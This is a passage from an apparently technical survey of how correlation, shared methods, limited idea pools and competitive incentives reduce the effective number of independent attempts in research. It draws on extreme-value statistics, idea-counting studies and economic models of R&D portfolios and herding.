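For Gaussian values, the inequality also implies that negatively correlated projects raise the record. *Moments of Maximum* (Finch, 2019) gives the expected best of two as √((1 − ρ)/π). This is 0.56 for independent projects and 0.80 for perfectly opposed ones, nearly as high as for three independent draws. Finch also considers three projects in a row, where neighbours have correlation ρ and the two ends have correlation ρ². The expected best peaks at 0.94 when ρ = −0.618, compared with 0.85 under independence.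 It falls again as ρ moves closer to −1, because the two end projects both become opposites of the middle one and so increasingly duplicate each other.

Negative correlation is useful for planning two or three projects, but a large field can gain very little from it. Gong and colleagues note that p equally correlated variables cannot have a correlation below −1/(p − 1). For a thousand researchers the limit is about −0.001, which would raise the expected record by 0.05%, as much as five or six extra independent draws would.

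### When the shared factor changes the shape of the record

Local dependence leaves the record's limiting distribution in one of the three usual types. A shared factor can change the shape altogether, because the record then depends on both the best individual's luck and the luck of the shared method. The standard deviation of the individual part is about 1.28/√(2 ln n), which shrinks as n grows, while that of the shared part stays at √ρ. The shared method contributes more of the uncertainty once ρ exceeds about 0.11 for a thousand researchers, or about 0.06 for a million. In a very large field with a fixed ρ, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the shared factor Z, so the record's distribution is approximately Gaussian instead of Gumbel.

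Something similar happens even if correlations fade, provided they fade slowly enough. Mittal and Ylvisaker (1975), in *Limit distributions for the maxima of stationary Gaussian processes*, studied stationary sequences in which values n steps apart have a correlation rₙ that tends to zero. The outcome depends on rₙ ln n:

- If rₙ ln n tends to zero, the limit is the Gumbel distribution, as Simeon Berman had already shown.
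- If it tends to a positive constant, the limit is a mixture of Gumbel and Gaussian.
- If it grows without bound, and the correlations fall smoothly enough, the limit is Gaussian.

The effective number of draws changes at the same point. Since n^(1−ρ) equals n × e^(−ρ ln n), a correlation of μ/ln n multiplies the number of draws by about e^(−μ). For a million researchers and μ = 1, a correlation of only 0.07 reduces the effective number by about 63% in this approximation.

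Li and Muirhead (2026), in *The maximum of a strongly correlated Gaussian process*, proved the Gaussian limit under weaker conditions and by a different method. They approximate the record's departure from its mean by a weighted average of all the values, where each value's weight is its probability of being the largest. In the one-factor model every researcher is equally likely to be best, so this is the ordinary average. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, the correlation between the field's average and its record across many reruns of history would be about 0.94, compared with about 0.09 for independent researchers. A field with a strong common factor therefore tends to have its best results when its ordinary results are also good.

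Sharing has much less effect when no single component reaches everyone. In *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications*, Heiny, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider values attached to pairs of items. Two values have correlation r if their pairs share an item and are independent otherwise, where r is at most 1/2. For example, each item could be a method and each pair a project that combines two methods. Heiny and colleagues prove that the record behaves like that of independent draws for any fixed r below 1/2, although many people had believed that the Gumbel limit breaks down once r exceeds 1/3. The behaviour changes only when r approaches 1/2 fast enough as the number of items grows.

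At r = 1/2, a project's value is the sum of its two methods' values divided by √2, so the best project combines the two best methods. With 45 methods there are 990 projects, equivalent to about 265 independent ones. This gives some support to Jones, who treats recipes as independent draws although they share ingredients, but it covers only Gaussian values and recipes with two ingredients.

A fixed total can also make every draw depend on every other. Majumdar and colleagues describe a model in which particles hop between sites while their total number stays fixed. When particles are scarce, the number at the fullest site follows the Gumbel type, even if the distribution for a single site would otherwise have a heavy tail, because the fixed total cuts off that tail. When the density of particles passes a critical value, one site holds a finite fraction of all the particles.

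### Heavy-tailed shared factors

The Gaussian model gives the shared and individual parts equally thin tails. Suppose instead that each result is Z + eᵢ, where Z has a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and eᵢ is standard Gaussian. The best of a thousand results is then about Z + 3.24. A single researcher exceeds a level of 100 about once in 10,000 trials, and at least one of the thousand does so about once in 9,400. The effective number of independent draws, m, is therefore about 1.07 at that level, so the other 999 researchers add almost nothing to the chance of exceeding it. If eᵢ has the Pareto tail and Z is Gaussian, the most extreme results come from individual researchers, and m approaches n at high levels.

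The very best results therefore depend on which part has the heavier tail. The correlation between researchers may be a poor guide to this, and it is undefined if the variance is infinite.

*Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence* (Herrmann, Hofert and Nešlehová, 2024) analyses a model in which each result is V/Eᵢ, where V is a positive random factor shared by everyone and the Eᵢ are independent exponential values with mean 1. A very small Eᵢ produces a very large result, so individual luck alone has a heavy tail with α = 1. If V has a finite mean, the record still grows at the same rate as with independent draws. For example, if V is itself exponential, the median record among a thousand researchers equals that of about 693 independent draws, and a million researchers are equivalent to about 693,000.

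If V has an infinite mean, m can grow much more slowly than n. Herrmann and colleagues include a case that one can solve exactly. Choose V so that the average of e^(−tV) is exp(−t^(1/β)) for every t > 0, with β > 1. For a given V, the chance that one result is at most x is e^(−V/x), and the chance that all n are at most x is e^(−nV/x). Averaging over V gives

F(x) = exp(−x^(−1/β)) and P(M ≤ x) = exp(−(n/x)^(1/β)) = F(x)^(n^(1/β)).

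So m = n^(1/β) exactly, at every level. With β = 2, the record of a thousand researchers has the same distribution as the best of about 32 independent draws. The formula n^(1−ρ) gave the same number as an approximation for the Gaussian model with ρ = 0.5. The failure of D(uₙ) rules out a constant positive θ in this model, but the limit of the record still belongs to one of the three usual types.

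In another of their examples, m stops growing. Each additional researcher adds 1 − p times as much to m as the one before, so

m = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which never exceeds 1/p. With p = 0.02, a thousand researchers are worth 50 independent ones, and so are a million. The effect resembles a ceiling on the number of distinct ideas, but here it comes from the dependence alone.

### Several schools with their own methods

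A field may also contain several schools, each with its own method. Suppose the thousand researchers split into schools of equal size, each school draws its own Z independently, and everything else stays as in the Gaussian model with ρ = 0.5.

| Number of schools | Researchers in each | Expected record | Effective number m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.29 | about 56 |
| 2 | 500 | 2.57 | about 120 |
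| 10 | 100 | 2.97 | about 400 |

Splitting the field into two schools more than doubles m. A field with one school would need to grow from 1,000 to about 4,300 researchers to reach the same expected record. The second school helps because the field draws Z twice and can use the better outcome. Halving the size of a school lowers its expected record only slightly, because the record grows so slowly with n.

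The calculation assumes that the second method is as good on average as the first and that its success is independent of the first method's. If most researchers chose the leading method because it was better, sending half of them to the second method could lower the record. If the schools shared data or equipment, their values of Z would be correlated and the gain would be smaller.

### Estimating m from a correlation matrix

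Geneticists often estimate an effective number of tests from the correlation matrix of n genetic markers. They calculate the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances of n uncorrelated combinations of the markers and add up to n. Every eigenvalue is 1 if the markers are independent, while one eigenvalue is n and the others are 0 if the markers are all identical. An estimator converts the spread of the eigenvalues into an effective number of tests between 1 and n.

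The one-factor model can be used to check such estimators. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, one eigenvalue is 500.5 and the other 999 are 0.5. One common formula, 1 + (n − 1)(1 − v/n), where v is the variance of the eigenvalues, gives 750. Another counts 1 for each eigenvalue of at least 1 and adds the fractional part of every eigenvalue, which gives 501. A third divides the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares, which gives 4. At the threshold a genetic scan needs for a 5% error rate, the true m is about 250.

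The estimators give different values because each summarises the matrix differently, and none uses the threshold. But m depends on the threshold, rising from 18 to 155 to 250 in this example as the threshold increases. The matrix also contains no information about tail dependence, so two fields with the same correlations can have very different records. This problem is milder in genetics, where the test statistics are close to Gaussian, than it would be for research results with heavy tails.

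Geneticists can also avoid an estimate by using a union bound, which treats all n tests as separate. Heiny and colleagues point out that this makes the threshold too strict when the tests are dependent. Dudbridge and Gusnanto's reshuffling is more reliable because it measures the distribution of the record directly. Nobody can shuffle the history of a research field, so an analyst would have to simulate its record from a model, and the answer would depend on the model's assumed tails.

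## A limited common pool: when extra searchers repeat old ideas

Researchers with the same training may also repeat one another, even if they don't copy their neighbours or depend on a single method. They know much the same things, so the same ideas occur to them. The pool size, T, is the number of distinct ideas that a given kind of searcher could ever produce. Once such searchers have found most of the pool, almost every further attempt repeats an old idea.

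### How many distinct ideas n attempts produce

Suppose every attempt is equally likely to produce any of the T ideas, and searchers do not know what the others have found. An attempt misses a particular idea with probability 1 − 1/T. After k attempts, the chance that the next one produces a new idea is therefore (1 − 1/T)ᵏ, or about e^(−k/T). Adding up these chances gives the expected number of distinct ideas in n attempts:

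1 + (1 − 1/T) + (1 − 1/T)² + … + (1 − 1/T)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ T(1 − e^(−n/T)).

The same sum, with p in place of 1/T, appeared in Herrmann and colleagues' example where m stops growing.

If an idea has the same value each time someone finds it, repeats cannot improve the record. The effective number of draws, m, is then close to the expected number of distinct ideas found. m cannot exceed T, because even unlimited attempts yield only the best of T values.

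The correlation between attempts barely indicates this limit. Two attempts have the same value if they hit on the same idea and unrelated values otherwise, so their correlation is 1/T, or 0.0005 for a pool of T = 2,000 ideas. In the Gaussian one-factor model, 10,000 researchers with that correlation would be equivalent to more than 9,900 independent ones, whereas 10,000 researchers who share a pool of 2,000 ideas are equivalent to fewer than 2,000.

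### Counting identical ideas

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, used this model to estimate T from five sets of ideas, 1,368 in all. Each set came from 47 to 63 students in courses on product development or innovation, who worked separately on the same brief and typically contributed five ideas each. One brief asked for physical products for college students priced under $50, and another asked for new classroom technologies. Each idea had a title and a short description. "Airplane Dating", for instance, was a service that would seat single passengers near each other.

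To estimate T, Kornish and Ulrich had to decide which ideas were the same. A set of 290 ideas contains 41,905 pairs, too many for raters to compare one by one. Instead, they gave university students lists of 68 to 85 ideas and asked them to group the similar ones, then pick out any that were "identical or essentially identical". They collected 230 responses and arranged the lists so that each pair of ideas appeared together on about four lists on average. Two ideas counted as identical if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had called them identical, or at least 50% under a looser threshold.

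One rater judged 49 ideas identical, which alone would have produced 1,176 matching pairs, so Kornish and Ulrich discarded the largest 5% of groups in each set. Raters could also match A with B and B with C but not A with C. At the looser threshold, a chain of such matches connected a "Backpack/Umbrella" with a hands-free coffee sleeve. Kornish and Ulrich therefore counted a group of ideas as one only if every idea in it matched every other.

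At the stricter threshold, between 87% and 96% of the ideas were unique, where a group of identical ideas counts as one unique idea.

| Data set | Ideas | Unique ideas | Share unique | Estimated T | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Ventures | 232 | 220 | 95% | 2,165 | 1,205 to 3,704 |
| Web-Based Products | 249 | 238 | 96% | 2,735 | 1,493 to 4,762 |
| New Products I | 290 | 271 | 93% | 2,115 | 1,333 to 3,333 |
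| New Products II | 286 | 267 | 93% | 2,056 | 1,299 to 3,226 |
| Classroom Technologies | 311 | 271 | 87% | 1,103 | 806 to 1,493 |

The first four estimates do not differ significantly from one another, but each is significantly larger than the one for Classroom Technologies. This seems reasonable because the classroom brief specified both a kind of solution and a setting.

### From 290 ideas to 10,000

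For New Products I, solving 271 = T(1 − e^(−290/T)) gives a T of about 2,115. To check, 290/2,115 is 0.137, e^(−0.137) is 0.872, and 2,115 × (1 − 0.872) is about 271.

The same formula applies to a much larger group of similar students. For 10,000 attempts, e^(−10,000/2,115) is 0.0088, so they would produce about 2,096 distinct ideas, or 99% of the pool. The first 5,000 attempts would yield about 1,916 of these and the next 5,000 only about 180. The expected record would be about 1.6s lower than with 10,000 independent draws under an exponential tail with mean s, and a little less than half as large under a Pareto tail with α = 2.

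After the first 290 ideas, the ratio of m to n is 0.93, so an analyst who saw only those ideas could easily conclude that the students were almost independent. The ratio falls to 0.21 by 10,000 attempts and continues towards zero. With the local dependence described earlier, the ratio settles at the extremal index θ, so a measurement at one sample size is useful at larger ones. With a limited common pool, such a measurement is useful at larger sample sizes only if the analyst also estimates the pool size T.

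The estimate of T is imprecise because it depends on very few repeats. With 2,115 equally likely ideas, about 20 of the 41,905 pairs should match, but chance could easily make that 15 or 25. Over the interval of 1,333 to 3,333 for T, 10,000 attempts would produce between about 1,330 and 3,170 distinct ideas. The interval accounts only for chance, and assumes that every idea is equally likely and that the raters used the right threshold for counting two ideas as the same.

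The calculation also assumes that searchers cannot see each other's results. Random search would need about 17,400 attempts on average to find all 2,115 ideas. People who knew what others had tried could skip those ideas and exhaust the pool in about 2,115 attempts. Communication can therefore remove most of the wasted effort, but it does not raise the limit unless it gives people ideas they could not have had before.

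### The chance that the next idea is new

The Good–Turing estimate is simpler and does not assume that all ideas are equally likely. If N ideas have been collected so far, counting repeats, and n₁ of them have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next attempt produces a new idea is about n₁/N. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, a University of Pennsylvania course page, presents this result from I. J. Good's 1953 paper, along with the corresponding estimate that the next attempt has about a 1 − n₁/N chance of repeating an earlier idea.

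Each of the N attempts would have been new to the people who made the others exactly when its idea appears nowhere else in the collection. This is true of n₁ attempts. Since the order of the attempts does not matter, n₁/N estimates the chance that the latest attempt was new, and the chance for the next one is nearly the same.

In New Products I, raters found no match for 247 of the 290 ideas at the stricter threshold. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore 85%, close to the pool model's 87%. For Classroom Technologies, the two figures are 68% and 75%. The wider gap suggests that some classroom ideas were much more popular than others, which fits with raters linking 45 of the 311 ideas into clusters of more than five.

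Good and George Toulmin extended the method from one further attempt to many. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) illustrates it with the naturalist Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. The expected number of new species in another two years is the alternating sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, which comes to 75.

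The same sum applies to New Products I, where the raters left 247 ideas unmatched and linked the rest into 15 pairs, three triples and one group of four. Another 290 attempts should produce 247 − 15 + 3 − 1 = 234 new ideas, and the pool model predicts 236. Because the Good–Toulmin estimate allows for ideas of any popularity, this agreement is good evidence that the pool model works over this range.

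We can learn little from a sample of 290 ideas about how many new ones 10,000 attempts would produce. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary distribution, nobody can reliably predict the number of new species (here, distinct ideas) in a further sample more than ln n times the size of the original sample, n, up to a constant factor. For 290 ideas, ln n is 5.7, but reaching 10,000 would take more than 33 times as many further attempts as the sample contains. They add that methods for estimating the total number of species have to assume a known minimum probability for each one, since otherwise any number of species could be too rare to have turned up.

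### Rare ideas that a small sample cannot reveal

Suppose half of all attempts go to 536 popular ideas and the other half to 10,000 rare ones. This pool is five times as large as the one Kornish and Ulrich estimated, but the expected number of distinct ideas in the first 290 attempts is the same.

| Attempts | Distinct ideas, 2,115 equally likely | Distinct ideas, 536 popular and 10,000 rare |
|---|---|---|
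| 290 | 271 | 271 |
| 580 | 507 | 510 |
| 1,000 | 797 | 813 |
| 10,000 | 2,096 | 4,471 |
| 100,000 | 2,115 | 10,469 |

The pattern of repeats would not help much to distinguish the pools either. After 290 attempts, about 17 ideas should have appeared exactly twice in the first pool and about 16 in the second. An analyst could not tell the pools apart from a sample of this size, even though one yields more than twice as many distinct ideas as the other by 10,000 attempts.

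Kornish and Ulrich did test unequal probabilities. They replaced equal chances with the relative frequencies they had observed, scaled to pools of different sizes, and looked for the size that best reproduced the data. The estimates of T rose by 4% to 10%, to 2,334 for New Products I. But this procedure assumes that the ideas nobody produced have the same mix of popularity as the observed ones, so it cannot detect a large group of much rarer ideas.

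Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the size of animal populations. The pool model comes from their capture–recapture method, in which they catch animals, release them and see how often they catch the same ones again. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) compares two populations, each surveyed on five occasions, that differ only in how the chance of capture varies between animals. They produce almost exactly the same proportions of animals caught once, twice and so on, but for every 100 animals caught, 83 more were never caught in one population and 156 in the other. Link concludes that any estimate of population size depends on an assumption about how the chance of capture varies, which cannot be tested with the data.

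Unequal popularity makes repeats more common than they would be in a pool of the same size where every idea was equally likely, so a model that ignores it will generally underestimate T. The estimates of around 2,000 are therefore safer to treat as rough lower bounds than as totals.

### What counts as the same idea, and for whom

T also depends on how finely the raters distinguish ideas. At the looser threshold, New Products I has 252 unique ideas instead of 271. Putting 252 into the formula reduces T from 2,115 to about 1,010, which is outside the 95% interval for the stricter threshold. For Classroom Technologies, T falls from 1,103 to about 400.

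Kornish and Ulrich also grouped ideas more broadly, using the raters' judgments of similarity. When they treated ideas that met the same specific need as one, New Products I contained 147 groups out of an estimated 225. When they used general categories such as travel, it contained 88 out of an estimated 103. The 290 attempts had therefore found only about an eighth of the ideas but about 85% of the categories. If changing any detail counts as creating a new idea, T has no limit.

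How finely to distinguish ideas when predicting the record depends on how their value varies. If two designs for a travel jewellery case would succeed or fail together, they count as one draw, and a T in the hundreds may be appropriate. If success depends mostly on details of the design, they are nearly two draws, and T should be in the thousands or higher. To choose T, an analyst would need to know how close in value similar ideas turn out to be, which raters cannot determine by judging only whether two descriptions look alike.

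Even with a fixed definition of an idea, T depends on the searchers as well as the problem. Kornish and Ulrich point out that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would come up with different ideas for surgical instruments. Changing the instructions can also change T. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) estimated a pool of about 3,700 product ideas for the language model GPT-4 with a basic prompt and 4,700 when the prompt made it work in steps. They used a computer measure of similarity, so these numbers are not comparable with the students' 2,115.

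Adding searchers with a different pool can therefore help far more than adding searchers of the same kind. If 10,000 attempts are split equally between two groups with separate pools of 2,115 ideas each, they yield about 3,830 distinct ideas, compared with 2,096 if both groups share one pool.

The two New Products sets provide limited evidence of how much pools may overlap. Students in the same course produced them in consecutive years, working from the same brief. Both sets contain groups of ideas about dirty dishes, alarm clocks and tangled cords, in similar proportions, but the first has many ideas about cycling and the second almost none. Raters compared ideas only within each year, so the number of exact matches between the years is unknown. If both classes drew evenly from the same 2,115 ideas, about 34 should have appeared in both sets, so counting the actual matches would be a useful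 test of the model.

### Whether common ideas are better ideas

The pool model correctly treats a repeated idea as a wasted attempt, but repetition may also be a sign that the idea is good. Kornish and Ulrich tested this by having participants rate each other's ideas from 1 to 10, with 10 to 20 ratings per idea. They then examined whether ideas in larger groups of similar ideas received higher ratings, adjusting for some raters being more generous than others.

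They ran ten tests, using two definitions of a group for each of the five data sets. Five of the tests showed a positive relation, one of them only at the 10% significance level, and none showed a significant negative one. They conclude that the most distinctive ideas are not generally the most valuable.

An idea's rating is only very weakly related to the size of its group. The correlation ranges from −0.018 to 0.064, so group size explains at most about 0.4% of the variation in ratings. In New Products II, where the effect is largest, each additional idea in a group that shares a need is associated with a rating 0.064 points higher. Kornish and Ulrich describe the results as not "extremely consistent or compelling". The statistical significance may be overstated, because the analysis of New Products I uses 3,366 separate ratings of only 290 ideas, and all the ratings of one idea share the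 same group size.

Peer ratings have a further weakness for this purpose, because the raters came from the same classes as the people who had the ideas. If many students care about storage in small rooms, many will suggest storage products and many will like them, whether or not the products would sell. Kornish and Ulrich mention such a shared interest as a possible explanation. They defend the ratings by citing earlier work in which such judgments correlated highly with customers' stated intention to buy, though stated intention does not guarantee commercial success.

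A relation between group size and average rating also does not show where the best idea will be found. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, including Ulrich, stress in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) that the quality of the best idea depends on the spread of quality as well as the average. Suppose quality follows a Gaussian distribution for both kinds of idea, with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 for common ideas, and a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2 for unusual ones. An unusual idea is then nearly three times as likely to exceed 8.5, despite the lower average.

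Evidence from working scientists supports the link between overlap and value more strongly. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews several attempts to measure how often researchers independently make the same discovery, and puts the rate at around 2% to 3% of academic papers at most. One of the best sources is structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared database before publication. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved independently received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. The extra citations could partly reflect the attention that two teams attract. But in *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured each protein's potential from what was known before the work began, and still found more competition for proteins with higher potential.

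Overlap may do less harm than the count of distinct ideas suggests if the best ideas are also more likely to occur to people. Suppose the best idea in a pool of 2,115 ideas is three times as likely to occur to someone as an average idea. The chance that 290 attempts find it is 34%, compared with 13% if all ideas are equally likely. Overlap may do more harm when nobody recognises an idea's importance in advance, and Clancy considers such ideas the most likely to go undiscovered for a long time. If such an idea is only a tenth as likely as average to occur to anyone, even 10,000 attempts have a 38% chance of finding it.

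## Why competing researchers make similar attempts: rewards, herding and copying

In the pool model, ideas simply occur to people. Professional researchers also choose which ideas to pursue, based on the rewards they expect and what they know of each other's work. Both factors can make their attempts more similar than shared training alone would.

### Two firms choosing projects on a line

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether competition leads firms to choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two firms each choose a project from a line that runs from 0 to 1, with the most conventional project at the midpoint. One firm chooses from the upper half and the other from the lower half, so they move apart by moving towards the ends. The closer two projects are on the line, the more strongly their results are correlated.

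The projects produce results with random values x₁ and x₂. Society uses only the better result, so it gains max(x₁, x₂). The firm with the better result wins a prize equal to the value of that result, and the other firm gets nothing.

Dasgupta and Maskin also assume that a project costs more the further it is from the midpoint, for example because unusual research needs unusual materials. Without this assumption, the firms would choose opposite ends of the line, because a lower correlation would benefit them and society at no extra cost. The firms choose at the same time, know each other's costs and prospects, and care only about expected profit. A firm's choice affects the correlation between its result and its rival's, but not how good the rival's result is on average.

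Since the winner's prize equals society's gain,

max(x₁, x₂) = firm 1's prize + firm 2's prize,

where one of the two prizes is always zero. Suppose firm 1 moves a little further from firm 2. Society gains the change in both expected prizes, less firm 1's extra cost, but firm 1 considers only its own prize and its own cost. Firm 2's results are as good on average as before, but more of its good results now come when firm 1 does badly, so firm 2's expected prize rises. Nobody pays firm 1 for this benefit. It therefore stops moving sooner than would be best for society, and so does firm 2.

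The proof needs two further conditions. The joint distribution of the results must be symmetric between high and low values, and when the projects move closer together, the probability of a pair of results must rise most if the two are equal and less the further apart they are.

### How large the effect can be

Suppose each of two firms has a 20% chance of success, success is worth $100 million, and if both succeed, each is equally likely to have finished first. Suppose also that two projects a distance d apart have correlation 1 − d, as in Dasgupta and Maskin's version of the model with only success or failure. The chance that both firms succeed is then 0.20 − 0.16d, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.20 + 0.16d.

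If one firm moves 0.1 further away, the chance of at least one success rises by 1.6 percentage points, which is worth $1.6 million to society. The firm that moves receives only $0.8 million of this, and its rival receives the rest.

If a project at a distance z from the midpoint costs an extra $20 million × z², the firms settle on projects 0.4 apart, although 0.8 would be best for society.

| | Firms' own choice | Best for society |
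|---|---|---|
| Distance between projects | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Correlation | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one success | 26.4% | 32.8% |
| Effective number of draws, m | 1.37 | 1.78 |

Some similarity between projects is worthwhile even for society, because the most unusual projects cost too much. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore warn that simultaneous discoveries are evidence of a problem only if they happen more often than is best for society. They add that historians rarely record failures, so counts of simultaneous discoveries leave out cases where several teams tried the same thing and none succeeded.

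Firms that choose similar projects need not be cautious. In a separate analysis, Dasgupta and Maskin treat projects as independent and let each firm choose its level of risk. They find that firms take more risk than is best for society if the density of results does not fall too quickly as values rise. A uniform distribution meets this condition but a Pareto distribution does not, so the finding may not apply in fields with heavy tails.

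### What happens when both succeed

In the example, two successful firms still share a prize of $100 million on average. Suppose instead that they both sell the new product and compete on price until neither makes a profit. A firm then earns money only if it succeeds alone. Moving 0.1 further away raises its expected profit by $1.6 million, the same amount that society gains, so the firms choose the efficient distance of 0.8. In Dasgupta and Maskin's equations for success and failure, the bias also shrinks as succeeding alone becomes more valuable relative to succeeding together.

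Sah and Stiglitz (1987) also assume fierce price competition, and find that the number of firms does not affect the total number of projects. Suppose a project costs $1 million and succeeds 10% of the time, and a firm that succeeds alone earns $20 million. If k independent projects are already under way, one more is worth 0.9ᵏ × 0.1 × $20 million to the firm that starts it, regardless of who owns the other k. Firms therefore run seven projects in total, whether there are two firms or seven. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) re-examines this result and shows that it no longer holds in general if firms compete less fiercely or form a cartel. It also shows that firms may diversify more than is best for society if a firm can block its rivals from a research path by getting there first.

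Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, finds that stronger competition increases the variety of research. In the model, exactly one of many approaches will work, and the approaches are equally likely to succeed and differ only in cost. Every firm that developed the right approach gets the innovation, and the other firms can no longer compete.

For example, suppose there are ten approaches, each with a 10% chance of working. A firm earns $100 million if it alone has the innovation and $30 million if one rival also has it. If nobody has it, every firm earns $20 million from its existing product. A firm that develops an approach nobody else is developing has a 10% chance of raising its profit from $20 million to $100 million, so it will spend up to $8 million. A firm that joins a rival on an approach has a 10% chance of earning $30 million instead of nothing, so it will spend only up to $3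 million.

If fiercer competition cuts the $20 million to $5 million and the $30 million to $10 million, these limits become $9.5 million and $1 million. Firms then try some expensive approaches that nobody had tried before, and fewer of them duplicate each other's work on the cheap ones.

Letina also finds that a merger tends to reduce both variety and duplication. US officials had worried about variety in 1998, when they blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that would have left the Defense Department with two suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems instead of three. But there may be too little variety even without a merger. Letina proves that in a large class of models where firms sell identical goods, they always explore too few ways of cutting their production costs.

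### Sharing a ranking without choosing the same target

Firms may choose different projects even when they all have the same information. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, suggest that if every drug company used the same algorithm to rank compounds, the companies would still not all pursue the top-ranked one, because only one of them could patent it. Hedden and Raghavan make this argument briefly and do not model it.

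A small example supports them up to a point. Suppose ten firms each test one of ten compounds, exactly one of which works. The algorithm gives the top compound a 28% chance and each of the others 8%. Firms that test the same compound are equally likely to get the patent if it works. If three firms test the top compound, each has a 9.3% chance of the patent. The other seven firms each test a different compound and have an 8% chance. A fourth firm would have only a 7% chance with the top compound, so no firm would gain by switching.

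Together the firms test eight compounds and find the drug 84% of the time, compared with 28% if they all tested the top compound and 100% if each tested a different one. So even firms that deliberately avoid their rivals can make choices that are too similar.

These models differ mainly in how much of the reward survives when several researchers succeed. In a product market, rivals with the same innovation may compete away most of their profits, so each has a strong reason to try something different. Scientists compete for credit instead. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that priority works much like a winner-takes-all prize, and a second discoverer does not usually destroy the credit for a discovery the way a second seller destroys a monopoly profit. Their conclusion that academics work on projects that are "far too similar" therefore seems more plausible for academic science than for industries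 with fierce price competition. The model does not quantify the effect in either setting.

### Herding when everyone sees the same evidence

Researchers can also crowd into the same fields without racing each other. Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, assumes that no two scientists do the same project, and still finds that they start too few new fields. Scientists choose projects one after another, and each knows how valuable every earlier project turned out to be. The first project in a new field has an expected value of zero, on a scale where a negative value means a disappointment. Once a field has produced a positive result, its next project has a higher expected value than a project in a new field. A scientist who wants to do the most valuable project available therefore stays in the existing field.

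In Mandler's simplest version, all projects in a field have the same value. Suppose that field values are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and that scientists have found a field with value 0.2. If the next scientist tries a new field instead, they lose 0.2 on average. But the new field has a 40% chance of being better than the old one, and if it is, all later scientists can move to it. Each later scientist therefore gains 0.16 on average. Trying a new field benefits science as a whole if at least two more scientists will follow, but no scientist will do it.

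In Mandler's model, scientists stop at the first field worth more than zero. This takes two attempts on average, and the field they settle in has an average value of 0.5. They therefore make only about two draws of field quality, however many projects they later complete. With 100 more scientists to come, it would be worth trying new fields until one was worth at least 0.82.

Scientists in the model herd because they have the same evidence and rank projects in the same way, not because they imitate better-informed colleagues. Rewarding them with citations does not necessarily help, because the founder of a field earns citations only if others follow. If each field had two lines of work, a scientist who wanted citations would start a new field only if it had a better than even chance of beating the current one. In the example, a new field never has that chance because the current field is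 already above average.

Poor communication can help scientists find a better field. If ten groups cannot see each other's results and each tries two fields on average, together they try about twenty, and the best of the ten fields they settle in is worth 0.91 on average. But while the groups remain isolated, the average scientist still works in a field worth 0.5. The other groups benefit only if they later learn about the best field and move to it.

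Mandler proves that when isolated groups begin to share their results, they later start no more new fields than if they had stayed isolated, and sometimes fewer. The total value of the research that follows can also be lower. The motivating example is from the late 1960s, when much of the particle physics community had abandoned quantum field theory for the newer bootstrap model. In Mandler's account, a Soviet group largely cut off from this fashion kept working on gauge fields, which later became the basis of the standard model.

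### Dead ends that stay secret

Poor communication has the opposite effect when researchers do not know what has already failed. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, study two firms that start on a risky line of research, which may be a dead end, and can switch to a safer but less valuable one. A firm that discovers the dead end switches without telling its rival, because it would rather the rival wasted time than followed it.

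This secrecy is wasteful because the rival may continue with research that cannot succeed, or may see no announcement of success, suspect a dead end, and abandon research that would have worked. When firms give up too early, the less productive firm always does so first. Firms have a reason to hide a failure unless the safer line of research is worthless.

Akcigit and Liu report that drug companies competing to develop the same drug typically try similar compounds and then drop them for the same reasons. They contrast this with the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited others to work openly on an unsolved problem on his blog. Twenty-seven people contributed more than 800 comments, including many failed ideas, and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days. One open project cannot show how long a secretive one would have taken, but the participants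 could at least avoid each other's mistakes. Akcigit and Liu propose that firms pay into a fund that rewards whoever reports a dead end.

How much time openness saves depends on how researchers choose what to try next. Suppose that one of 100 compounds works and ten firms each test one compound a month. The average number of months until a firm finds the right compound is as follows.

| | Failures kept secret | Failures published |
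|---|---|---|
| Each firm picks untested compounds at random | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| All firms follow the same ranking | 50.5 | 50.5 |

A firm that keeps its failures secret avoids repeating its own tests but may repeat those of others. The bottom row assumes that the firms share a ranking that is no better than chance. All ten then test the same compound as each other each month, so they learn nothing new from published failures. If the shared ranking instead placed the right compound fifth on average, the firms would find it in five months, sooner than in any of the cases above.

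### Which results to share

More openness therefore increases herding but reduces the repetition of dead ends. Publishing only failures would still reduce that repetition, but it could also cause herding, because a misleading failure can put everyone off a good idea.

Hedden and Raghavan simulate this problem with two options whose success rates are unknown. A thousand people choose in turn, each taking the option with the better average so far. If everyone sees every result, an unlucky run can make all of them abandon the better option, and they never gather the evidence that would correct the mistake. Splitting people into groups that do not share results made their combined evidence less likely to favour the wrong option, and adding more groups reduced the risk further. Hedden and Raghavan prove that separate groups identify the better option more often whenever the sequence of choices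 is long enough.

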